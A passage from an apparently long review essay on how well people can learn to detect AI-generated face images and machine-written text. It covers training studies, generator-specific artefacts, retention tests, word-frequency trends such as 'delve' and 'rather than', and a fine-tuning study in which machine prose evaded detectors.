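The paper's signal detection results support the recalculation because they average the two groups correctly. The rates in the table imply that d′ rose by about 0.4 and the criterion moved by about −0.1, close to the published values. If accuracy had risen by 14 points on real photographs and only 4 on generated images, the criterion would have moved the other way, towards answering "real".

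The course still seems to have taught a skill. The rise in d′ is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and the analysts caught more fakes without wrongly flagging more real photographs. The study had no untrained group, so practice alone could explain some of the gain, but probably not much, since the untrained group in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* barely improved.

### Why real photographs are hard

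Matthew Groh, who taught the course, told Kwok that recognising real images as real is "actually the hardest thing to do", because the only evidence is the absence of artefacts.

Mistakes about real photographs also add up when most pictures are genuine. At the average rates in the table, an analyst screening 1,000 images, 50 of them generated, would catch about 39 fakes before the course and 43 after it. The analyst would wrongly flag about 340 real photographs before the course and about 310 after it. A true gain of 14 points would have prevented about 135 of these false alarms instead of about 30, so the correction matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for such a course.

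Even so, a course about artefacts that does not increase false alarms is unusual, and its content may explain why. Groh's examples came from a manual, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*, which sorts errors into five categories:

- **Anatomical:** extra fingers, or teeth that overlap the lips.
- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, or a scene that looks like a film still.
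- **Functional:** objects that could not work, such as a stethoscope whose earpieces merge.
- **Physical:** shadows and reflections that do not match the scene.
- **Sociocultural:** behaviour that would be odd in the setting, such as colleagues hugging in a Japanese office.

The manual also shows real photographs with oddities that could be mistaken for AI errors. In one, Joe Biden's eyes look black and hollow because the picture is low-resolution. In another, a Ukrainian soldier wears a strange-looking band of blue tape, which Ukrainian forces used to identify one another. The manual warns that the effects of makeup, photo editing and compression can all look like AI errors, and tells readers to look for several signs before deciding.

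The course included 50 generated images and seven real photographs, some with flaws from compression or poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove an image is generated. Groh also told them to ask whether an image showed anything that generators tend to do badly. If it didn't, the lack of errors would be only weak evidence that the image was real. This advice may have reduced false alarms, but no group took the course without it, so its effect is unknown.

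### Portraits and whole bodies

Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 39.8 points on portraits and no significant change on full-body images (−11.6), posed groups (−5.2) or candid scenes (+8.7). The portrait figure can't be a gain in accuracy, because the analysts started at 69% and would have ended at 109%. It is again a difference between the groups' improvements, as are the other three estimates, and it suggests that the portraits in set A were much easier than those in set B.

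A separate image-by-image comparison does suggest that the course helped most with portraits. It compares untrained and trained analysts' answers on the same picture, so unequal image sets don't distort it. Accuracy rose on 65 of the 97 images and fell on 32. Portraits were concentrated among the largest gains, while full-body images and posed groups were common among the largest declines. Each image had only about 13 judgements before the course and 13 after, so this is a rough guide to where the course helped, and the size of the benefit on portraits remains unknown.

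Kamali and colleagues suggest that analysts had relied on hands, fingers and body proportions, which close-up portraits mostly leave out. The course also taught them to notice waxy skin and uneven detail, which are easiest to see when a face fills the frame. In full-body images, the analysts could already see the signs they knew, so the new ones added less.

The analysts' written reasons fit this explanation. The share that mentioned anatomy fell from 58% to 44%, while mentions of style rose from 13% to 20% and mentions of objects that could not work rose from 30% to 39%. One analyst wrote, "chair seats don't levitate, usually." None of these shifts is large enough to rule out chance, and only 11 people gave reasons both before and after the course. The researchers used Claude to sort the comments into categories, which could have introduced errors.

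Analysts with no background in digital forensics started lowest, at about 63%, and gained about 9 points. Those with more than a year's experience started at 74% and gained about 2 points. With only about ten people in each group, these differences are also uncertain.

The test favoured the course in several ways. Its fakes came from the same three generators as the examples in the lesson, so the experiment shows that the skill transfers to new items but did not test whether it transfers to a new generator. Kamali and colleagues had also built the original collection partly to illustrate the five categories of error that Groh taught. Five of the test images appeared in the lesson, which could account for about 1.5 points of the overall gain if every analyst remembered them perfectly. Nobody retested the analysts later, and the generators were about two years old when the paper appeared in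 June 2026.

### Five ways of teaching the same signs

Geissler and colleagues compared teaching methods in a much larger sample. They recruited 1,200 US adults, kept 1,112 after quality checks, and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of five short lessons.

The text lesson gave five hints, one for each category of error in the 2024 manual. The visual lesson added an example to each hint, such as a saucer floating under a cup. In the game, people saw the same hints and examples and had 30 seconds to click on each error for points. In the feedback lesson, people judged five real and five generated images without hints and learned after each whether they were right. The last lesson was a paragraph on how image generators work.

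Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them generated. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 new people, after registering their hypotheses and analysis. The values of d′ below are calculated from the average rates.

| Lesson | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate, repeat | False-alarm rate, repeat | d′, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 68.5% | 16.7% | 1.45 |
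| Text | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 79.8% | 22.3% | 1.60 |
| Visual | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 81.1% | 16.9% | 1.84 |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 77.7% | 25.2% | 1.43 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 69.2% | 15.0% | 1.54 |
| How AI works | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 71.8% | 19.8% | 1.43 |

The text and visual lessons significantly raised the hit rate both times. The game did so only in the repeat, where players also flagged more real photographs as fake, so their sensitivity was no better than the control group's. Adding points and a timer to the visual lesson seems to have removed most of its benefit. Perhaps players concentrated on finding the error in a picture they already knew was fake, which is a different task from deciding whether a picture has one.

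Feedback alone did not help, although it had worked for Czech readers of machine-written text. Geissler and colleagues suggest that ten trials were too few. People also had little chance to find a pattern in the images, because each of the five fakes showed a different kind of error. In most of the pairs shown to the Czech readers, the machine had written the easier passage, so they had a consistent pattern to learn.

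The evidence is too weak to support Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. Each person judged only five real photographs per session, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. In the first experiment, the visual lesson could have reduced accuracy on real photographs by as much as nine points. The repeat experiment is more reassuring about the visual lesson, because people who took it had almost the same false-alarm rate as the control group.

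The visual lesson raised d′ by about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.4 in the repeat, and the analysts' half-hour with an expert raised it by 0.36. Kamali and colleagues suggest that their analysts may have got better at recognising real images because they saw 50 examples from three generators, while the visual lesson used five. But little difference remains once the analysts' gains are averaged correctly. Five well-chosen pictures may teach nearly as much as 50, though the two studies used different people and images.

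There is also weak evidence that the visual lesson transfers to other generators. Four of its five examples came from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the fifth was a viral picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. In one of the two test sets, half of the fakes came from DreamStudio, a web tool for Stable Diffusion, and the rest had gone viral online. The lesson raised the hit rate by about 14 points on that set and 12 on the other, which did include a DALL-E 3 image. These generators came from the same period and made similar mistakes, so a much newer one would be a harder test.

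Two weeks later, people judged the set they had not yet seen. In the first experiment, 764 people returned, and no lesson still had a significant effect. The visual group caught 68.4% of fakes, down from 74.3%, while the control group caught 63.5%. In the repeat, the visual group still caught significantly more fakes than the control group, 77.5% against 68.9%. Some of the benefit probably lasts two weeks, but much of it may fade. Forgetting is the likely cause of any decline, because both sets came from the same collection and the researchers had swapped their order between groups.

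## Five image generators and a retest after five months

Geissler and colleagues tested how well people remembered a lesson on artefacts after two weeks, while Guo and colleagues retested people after five months. Guo and colleagues also compared portraits from five image generators, released between 2020 and 2025, and tested whether a course works better when it is tailored to the generator whose images people will see.

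The generators were StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, a 2023 GAN called GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a diffusion model that anyone can download and run) and the image tool that ChatGPT offered with GPT-5 in 2025. Guo and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, and 524 passed the quality checks. They randomly assigned each person to one generator and one of two courses. The general course covered all five generators, and the specific course covered only the assigned one. All the fakes in a person's tests came from the assigned generator.

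### From mismatched earrings to a polished look

To prepare the courses, Guo and colleagues inspected 500 real photographs and 100 portraits from each generator and listed 18 kinds of artefact. The table shows how often seven of these appeared. The figures for earrings and eyeglasses cover only faces wearing them.

| Artefact | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
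| Mismatched earrings | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Mismatched sides of eyeglasses | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None | None |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Odd pattern in the skin | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| Overly smooth skin | None | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | None | None | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |
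| Oversimplified background | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% | Over 50% | 20–50% |

Faults in small details, such as teeth and accessories, are common in the GAN portraits and absent from GPT-5's. Most portraits from the two newest generators look too perfect overall, a tell that the annotators never recorded in the GAN faces. The skin in StyleGAN3 portraits often has a pattern of tiny ovals or diamonds, visible only when the picture is enlarged.

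Related generators share most of their artefacts. StyleGAN2's and StyleGAN3's portraits had the same 13 of the 18 artefacts. Only two of those, hair that merges with the skin and an oversimplified background, also appeared in GPT-5's portraits.

These frequencies are rough. A different annotator labelled each generator's portraits, so a strict annotator could make one generator look worse than another, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels. Guo and colleagues also don't report how often the same features appear in real photographs. Many real portraits have a plain or blurred background, so a simplified background may be weak evidence of a fake even if it is common among fakes.

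### Newer portraits were often easier to spot

Before and after the course, each person judged ten single portraits, half of them real, and ten pairs, each pairing a real face with a generated one. The table shows accuracy on the single portraits.

| Generator | Before general course | After | Change, in points | Before specific course | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | +11.1 | 58.0% | 68.4% | +10.4 |
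| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | +6.7 | 65.1% | 79.2% | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | +4.5 | 70.0% | 83.3% | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | −6.8 | 89.4% | 97.4% | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | +0.6 | 82.0% | 93.9% | +11.9 |

Untrained people did worst with the oldest generator, getting about 57% right, and best with Stable Diffusion 3.5, at about 89%. With GPT-5, the newest, one group got 75% right and the other 82%. The number of artefacts does not explain this order, since GPT-5's portraits showed only five of the 18. Guo and colleagues suggest that people notice an over-polished look without training, but overlook faults in texture and small details until somebody points them out.

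Participants' answers in Kim and Kim's experiment fit this explanation. They most often said they had used a painting-like appearance, texture and intuition as clues. Phone users who named any one of these clues scored two to four points higher, after adjustment for age, sex and the other clues. Accuracy in that experiment was high with both generators. Kim and colleagues report 88.9% for Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o.

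The choice of real photographs may have exaggerated the advantage with newer generators. Both experiments used photographs from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits, and Nvidia trained StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 on it too. StyleGAN faces are therefore likely to resemble the real photographs in framing and finish, while a GPT-5 portrait may stand out because it looks like a studio picture among snapshots. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* mixed professional-looking photographs in with the Flickr ones, and untrained people still caught far more of the diffusion faces than of the StyleGAN2 faces.

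Newer generators can also produce fakes that are very hard to spot. Pavão's participants got only 54% right on difficult Midjourney portraits and improved little over repeated sessions. A forger who asks for an amateur snapshot, or discards every result that looks too polished, might fool far more people than we would expect from Guo's figures.

### A course made for the right generator

The general course had a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Each specific course had a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. Both kinds of course explained the right answer after each question. The videos told people to look first at the background and overall style, and then zoom in on the face and accessories.

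The specific courses were much shorter, yet people who took them usually gained more. The contrast was greatest with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where accuracy on single portraits fell by 6.8 points after the general course and rose by 8.0 after the specific one. With GPT-5, accuracy rose by 0.6 points after the general course and 11.9 after the specific one. The difference between the courses was clearly larger than chance only for these two generators. With StyleGAN2, the courses worked about equally well. Three of the five generators in the general course were GANs, so much of its advice probably applied to StyleGAN2 faces too.

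The gains themselves are less certain than the differences between the courses. Everyone assigned to a generator judged the same images, and Guo and colleagues do not describe swapping the image sets between groups, as Kamali and colleagues did with the intelligence analysts. If the portraits in the later test happened to be harder, every gain for that generator would look too small, but this would affect both courses equally. It is therefore fairly clear that people facing Stable Diffusion 3.5 gained about 15 points more from the specific course than from the general one, but less clear how much harm the general course did.

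Guo and colleagues recommend courses specific to one generator, but outside an experiment people seldom know which generator made a picture. Such a course could suit an investigator who is tracking a group of fake accounts and knows which tool their owners use. Most other people would have to learn the signs of every common generator, and a course covering them all would be much like the general one.

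Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the course had worked. Overall, 89.9% said it had improved their ability to spot fakes. But about a fifth of participants had taken the general course and been tested on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, and in those two groups average accuracy on single portraits did not meaningfully rise. Even if everyone who found the course unhelpful was in those groups, more than half of the people in them must have thought it had helped.

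### Why the general course raised false alarms

Untrained people already caught more than 90% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 portraits, so the general course could hardly raise the hit rate. But it led people to flag more real photographs as generated. Overall accuracy fell by 6.8 points. Real photographs made up half of the test, so if the hit rate stayed level, accuracy on them fell by about 14 points.

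With GPT-5, the general course raised hits and false alarms by similar amounts, so accuracy barely changed. The general course also raised false alarms with StyleGAN3, but it raised hits more. None of the specific courses significantly raised false alarms.

Results from the pairs suggest that people had become more suspicious without losing any skill. General suspicion can't affect how often someone picks out the real face in a pair, and those who took the general course and were tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images did so in 92.7% of pairs beforehand and 93.2% afterwards.

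The more tells people look for, the more likely they are to find one in a genuine picture. If each sign appeared in 5% of real photographs, independently of the others, and a judge called a face fake whenever any sign was present, the judge would wrongly flag 23% of real photographs with a list of five signs and 60% with a list of 18. Real judges are less mechanical than this, but the general course did teach people to check whether accessories matched. The annotators found no mismatched earrings or eyeglasses among GPT-5's portraits, so when people were judging that generator's images against real ones, a mismatch would more likely have meant a real photograph.

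Guo and colleagues add that a mixture of tells from different generators may be too much to keep in mind. Either explanation would apply to other courses that add new tells without dropping old ones.

Guo and colleagues also propose that apps and websites show an authentic face beside a suspect one, because people did better with pairs. But most of that advantage arises because pairs are easier for any judge. Before training, people tested on GPT-5's images got about 78% of single portraits right. Someone with that level of skill and no bias toward answering "real" or "fake" would get about 87% of pairs right, and the actual figure was about 85%. Participants also knew that one face in each pair was fake. Someone comparing a stranger's profile picture with a photograph known to be real wouldn't know whether the profile picture was fake, so the comparison might help less.

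### What people remembered after five months

Five months later, 342 of the 524 people returned. Without seeing the course again, they repeated the test they had taken straight after it and then judged 20 new single portraits.

For the repeated test, Guo and colleagues made 20 comparisons, one for each combination of generator, course and format (single portraits or pairs). None showed a significant decline. The changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4.

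Each comparison involved about 34 people, so only a large decline would have counted as significant. The threshold was also strict because the researchers made 20 comparisons at once. If individual scores typically shifted by about 18 points between the two tests, a group's average would have had to fall by roughly nine points to pass it. The largest drop in accuracy, from 76.3% to 69.0%, was among people who took the general course and judged pairs with StyleGAN2 faces. The full group in that condition had averaged 62.0% before the course, so about half of the improvement may have been lost.

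Guo and colleagues report that scores generally stayed close to their post-course levels. Widespread forgetting would still have shown up as lower scores in most of the groups.

Scores rose most among people who took the general course and judged single portraits with fakes made by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their score went from 79.8% to 86.2%, close to the full group's 88.0% before any training. Perhaps their extra suspicion had worn off, though a change of this size could also be due to chance.

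Scores on the new portraits were similar, which makes it unlikely that people did well only because they recognised old pictures. Guo and colleagues treat this result as descriptive because they had not matched the new portraits to the earlier ones. Nobody without training judged the new portraits, so it is hard to say whether a good score reflects the course or an easy set of portraits.

A third of the participants did not return for the retest, and those who found the task easy may have been more willing to come back. Readers can check this from the published figures in only two conditions, the ones with the largest fall and the largest rise. In both, the returning participants' average score straight after the course was within about two points of the full group's, higher in one condition and lower in the other.

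About 62% of those who returned said they remembered at least some of the course. When asked what they looked for, 78% mentioned unnatural skin and 74% an overly perfect style. Among people who had taken a specific course, confidence had fallen from 3.67 to 3.41 out of 5, but accuracy had not significantly declined.

The experiment had no untrained group. This matters less for the immediate gains, because practice alone did little in the face experiments that measured it. It matters more for the five-month retest, because participants probably went on seeing AI-generated pictures online and may have learned from them. If untrained people had improved just as much over those months, the course would have no lasting benefit, even though the scores of those who took it held steady. The 20-day retest in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* included untrained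 people, but it covered a much shorter period.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

Because the returning participants faced the same generator as before, their steady scores are evidence against forgetting but say nothing about obsolescence.

Guo and colleagues did not test transfer to a new generator in the main experiment either. People who took a course on one generator saw only that generator's fakes in their tests, and the general course covered all five generators. The general course did not help with GPT-5, which is at best a hint about transfer. Much of its advice concerned faults that GPT-5's portraits lacked, and an outdated course would have the same problem.

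No published experiment appears to have trained people on faces from one generator and then tested them on faces from a very different one. Gray et al. and Dawel et al. each used StyleGAN3 faces for both training and testing.

Chen and colleagues came closest, with lessons on StyleGAN3 and tests that included StyleGAN2. Their written tutorial may have helped people spot faces from StyleGAN2, which the lessons left out. Across the three tests, people who had both the tutorial and the labelled examples caught 53.5% of StyleGAN2 faces, against 46.1% for those who had only the examples, a borderline significant difference. But Guo's table lists the same 13 artefacts for both generators, so a lesson about one should help with the other. Outside portraits, the closest evidence comes from Geissler and colleagues, whose visual lesson helped people spot fakes from other generators of the same period.

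Studies that mix generators can't settle the question unless they teach and test each generator separately. In *AI Synthesised Faces*, McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025) gave people a tutorial on common artefacts and tested them on both GAN and diffusion faces, but their preliminary results don't separate the two. Trained people got 62.0% right and untrained people 55.0%, though sensitivity (d′) hardly differed, at 0.34 and 0.26. The criterion was −0.56 with training and 0.01 without it, so the tutorial had mainly made people more likely to answer "AI". These figures would fit a test in which about two-thirds of the faces were fake, where answering "AI" more often raises accuracy by itself.

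Automatic detectors have a similar difficulty. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested them on images from 42 generators and found that how well detection transferred depended strongly on the generator.

Guo and colleagues have published their course materials and data, so the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give each specific course to new participants, test every group on all five generators, and include a group with no course. Judging by the list of artefacts, a course on StyleGAN2 should help people with StyleGAN3 but do little for GPT-5. A course on Stable Diffusion 3.5 should help with GPT-5, because its portraits had all five artefacts that the annotators found in GPT-5's. If those predictions held, a teacher could inspect about a hundred portraits from a new generator to estimate whether an old course was still worth giving.

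## How the signs of machine-written text change

Guo and colleagues compared image generators by inspecting a hundred portraits from each. Nobody appears to have tested readers on text from a similar series of language models. But scientific papers and web pages have dates, so researchers can trace a rough history of each sign by counting how often a word or phrase appears each year.

### Words that became notorious

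Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared this forecast with the actual count. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in about 14 times as many and "showcasing" in about 11 times as many. More common words rose less steeply but in more papers. "Potential" appeared in about five more abstracts per hundred than forecast.

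The pandemic had also changed vocabulary, but nearly all of the 190 unusually frequent words in 2021 concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words were unusually frequent, and 379 of them were words of style, mostly verbs. Kobak and colleagues concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. The method works only on large collections, because a single use of "potential" is almost no evidence about who wrote a particular abstract.

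In March and April 2024, two studies named "intricate", "pivotal", "realm", "showcasing" and several other words as favourites of ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in nearly 1.3 million abstracts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Use of the named words began to fall in April 2024, and "delve" had peaked in the first three months of that year. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracted less attention, were still becoming more common at the end of 2024.

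A word's use can fall from its peak and still be higher than before ChatGPT. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) looked for the same 379 style words in 1.2 million open-access papers. Almost all of the words were still more frequent in abstracts in 2025 than before ChatGPT. The researchers estimate that by December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of a language model's help somewhere in the main text. Much of the evidence now comes from words that no reader would notice, such as "these", which appeared in 50% of that month's abstracts, compared with a forecast of 33%.

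### Dashes and stock sentence patterns

Other signs spread later than the vocabulary did. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled almost half a million English-language webpages from a public archive. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Half-year | Words typical of AI | Em dashes | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
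| Late 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Early 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Late 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Early 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Early 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 2.4 |

Words typical of machine-written text had become roughly twice as common by early 2024, and their frequency has changed little since. Dashes showed no clear rise until 2025, then became more than twice as common. Someone who studied machine-written webpages in 2023 would have learned to look for the words but would have had little reason to look for dashes.

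These figures are coarse. Pew Research Center counted ordinary words such as "key" and "essential" along with "delve", so a fall in one notorious word might not show in the total. The archive also mixes old pages with new ones, which makes changes in new writing look smaller than they are. The rise in dashes looks steeper in a narrower sample. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter site Substack and found about one dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in the first months of 2026.

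The best measurements on current models concern the phrase "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found it about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in papers from 2019. They also gave several language models the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers and asked them to write the full papers. The table shows uses per 1,000 words in the models' first drafts. The Claude results are based on a smaller selection of the same papers.

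| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o, which wrote the machine text in the Czech feedback trial, used the phrase no more often than people did. GPT-6 Sol used it about 18 times as often as the original authors, and at least once in each of its 200 papers. So a reader who had practised on GPT-4o's output in 2024 could not have learned this sign, however good the feedback. The new habit is specific to this phrase. "Instead of", which means nearly the same, became rarer in published papers between 2019 and 2026.

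### A public list of signs and its revisions

Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a guide to signs of AI writing to help one another find undisclosed chatbot text. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries* lists some of these signs, which include overblown symbolism, a promotional tone and phrases in groups of three.

The editors have reworded the guide's cautions. In a September 2025 copy, in *Wikipedia discussion* (2025), they call the contents "observations, not rules". By October, according to FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), they were telling readers that they could keep using em dashes and that some signs might not apply outside Wikipedia. Another version covers comments and other content as well as articles and drafts.

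Copies of the guide also differ on how likely polished text is to have deeper problems. In one copy, the editors write that these "can be" present once the surface defects are gone, while the wording reproduced in beSpacific's *Signs of AI writing* is that they "likely will" be. The editors also ask people not to fix only the signs, because that could make the text harder to detect and leave its real faults in place.

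This advice rests on the editors' long experience with suspect articles. Nobody appears to have published hit rates and false-alarm rates for the guide's signs, so it is unclear which of them would help a new reader. Such rates also appear to be missing for *ai writing markers*, a dataset that draws on the guide and lists when each sign was in use. It dates "delve" and "tapestry" from 2023 to mid-2024, and the figurative "underscore" from 2023 to 2026. The date for "delve" agrees with Geng and Trotta's counts, but the dataset supports its dates only with short notes.

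### Why the signs change

Developers cause some of the changes when they train new models. The "rather than" experiment is good evidence for this, because every model received the same instructions and nobody edited the output. It's less clear which part of training produced the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the stage at which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. However, they tested Tülu 3, a small open model, at three points in its training, and the phrase was rare at all three.

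A developer can also make a tell optional. In November 2025, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that its new model was better at following instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if a user asked it to. The blog post *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* half-jokingly called the loss of this "visible watermark" regrettable. Pew's count of dashes was higher for early 2026 than for late 2025, but a page without any dashes became weaker evidence of a human writer.

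Reducing a model's use of one phrase may increase its use of a similar one. When GPT-6 Sol rewrote its papers after a critical review, its use of "rather than" fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Zamaraeva and colleagues caution that "X, not Y" seldom replaced "rather than" within the same sentence, so the change was in the model's overall style.

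Users change the signs too, by editing a draft or asking for different wording. The main evidence comes from Geng and Trotta, who point out that words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after they became notorious. Other researchers had attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which was not released until May. Geng and Trotta also asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to revise abstracts, and it still added the notorious words. When they told it to avoid four of them, it used those words less but did not drop them entirely.

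This argument is persuasive, but it depends on a gap of only about a month, and companies also adjust their chatbots between named releases. Authors also don't remove every sign. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026 and found that "rather than" was slightly more frequent in the latest versions. Perhaps few authors knew yet that the phrase was a sign of machine-written text. Zamaraeva's team did know, and they cut ten uses of it by hand from their own paper, much of which they had drafted with Claude.

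Editing may also distort comparisons between groups of writers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the United Kingdom were written with help from a language model. British authors may use these tools less, or, as Kobak and colleagues note, native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, in which case the British figure is too low.

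The third possible cause, for which the evidence is weakest, is that people pick up the models' habits and write that way unaided. Word counts can't distinguish a sentence that ChatGPT polished from one whose author has read a lot of ChatGPT's output. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people imitate the models in speech and some that people deliberately avoid the suspect words, and say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Like Kobak and colleagues, they expect imitation to have a small, slow effect compared with direct use of the tools. Academic style also drifts for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that use of the passive voice had almost halved and authors' references to themselves had nearly doubled, mostly through slow trends that began long before chatbots.

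False alarms can rise even if nobody imitates a model, because readers start to suspect ordinary phrases. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two researchers to guess whether short passages came from a person or a language model. Among passages from 2019 papers, one researcher suspected a machine in 41% of those with "rather than" and 21% of those without any such contrast. The other did so in 24% and 11%. The phrase therefore roughly doubled the false alarms on text written before ChatGPT. Neither researcher could tell the GPT models' passages from the 2019 ones better than chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two readers and they seldom agreed. But more than a third of 2019 papers contained the phrase at least once, so a judge who relied on it could accuse many innocent authors.

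### When a model learns one author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides a strong test of what happens when machine-written text loses the stock phrasing that judges may treat as a sign of poor writing. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the new passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine passage.

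The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete books of one living author, leaving out the passage that the writers had imitated. Each version wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human imitations of the same author.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online judged the pairs without knowing which passage was the machine's. No writer judged their own work. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage, and in another, the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage.

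| | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, ordinary models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the ordinary models are calculated from their odds ratios in the same way. They describe the trained writers' initial preference for human passages as six- to eight-fold, but they divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same preference twice. The writers chose the human passage between two and three times as often as the machine's.

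After fine-tuning, the writers preferred the machine's prose 58% of the time. The margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%, so the preference is real but modest. The other readers had already favoured the ordinary models' writing, and they favoured the fine-tuned models' writing more strongly.

The automatic detector Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages, 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned models' passages, and none of the human passages. GPTZero, another detector, caught 91% of the ordinary models' passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning, a short course of extra training that cost a median of $81 per author, had therefore removed nearly all the signs that these two programs detect.

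With the ordinary models, the trained writers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more likely to be machine-written. That link mostly disappeared after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of clichés and similar quirks. But by their own estimate, the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link, and three measured features of style together for about 25%, so most of what put the writers off remains unidentified.

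Fine-tuning changed more than the signs of machine writing. It may have taught each model an author's rhythm and way of observing, and so made the prose better by anyone's standard. In fiction, a cliché is a flaw as well as a sign of machine writing, so the writers may have been right to mark it down. The first stage also used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors. The human passages were paid imitations, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the machine's prose to Han Kang's own.

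Equating stock phrasing with poor writing would have worked on the ordinary models' passages, but that rule gives no reason to reject a bad passage without clichés and doesn't help in recognising a good one. The trained writers seem to have had other standards. Once the familiar signs had gone, their agreement with one another about quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they weren't choosing at random, though less experienced judges might have been.

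Some of the writers found the outcome hard to accept. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), based partly on interviews after the experiment, reports that after learning they had preferred AI writing, many of them argued that the worth of writing lies in the process and intention behind it.

### Signs that may last longer

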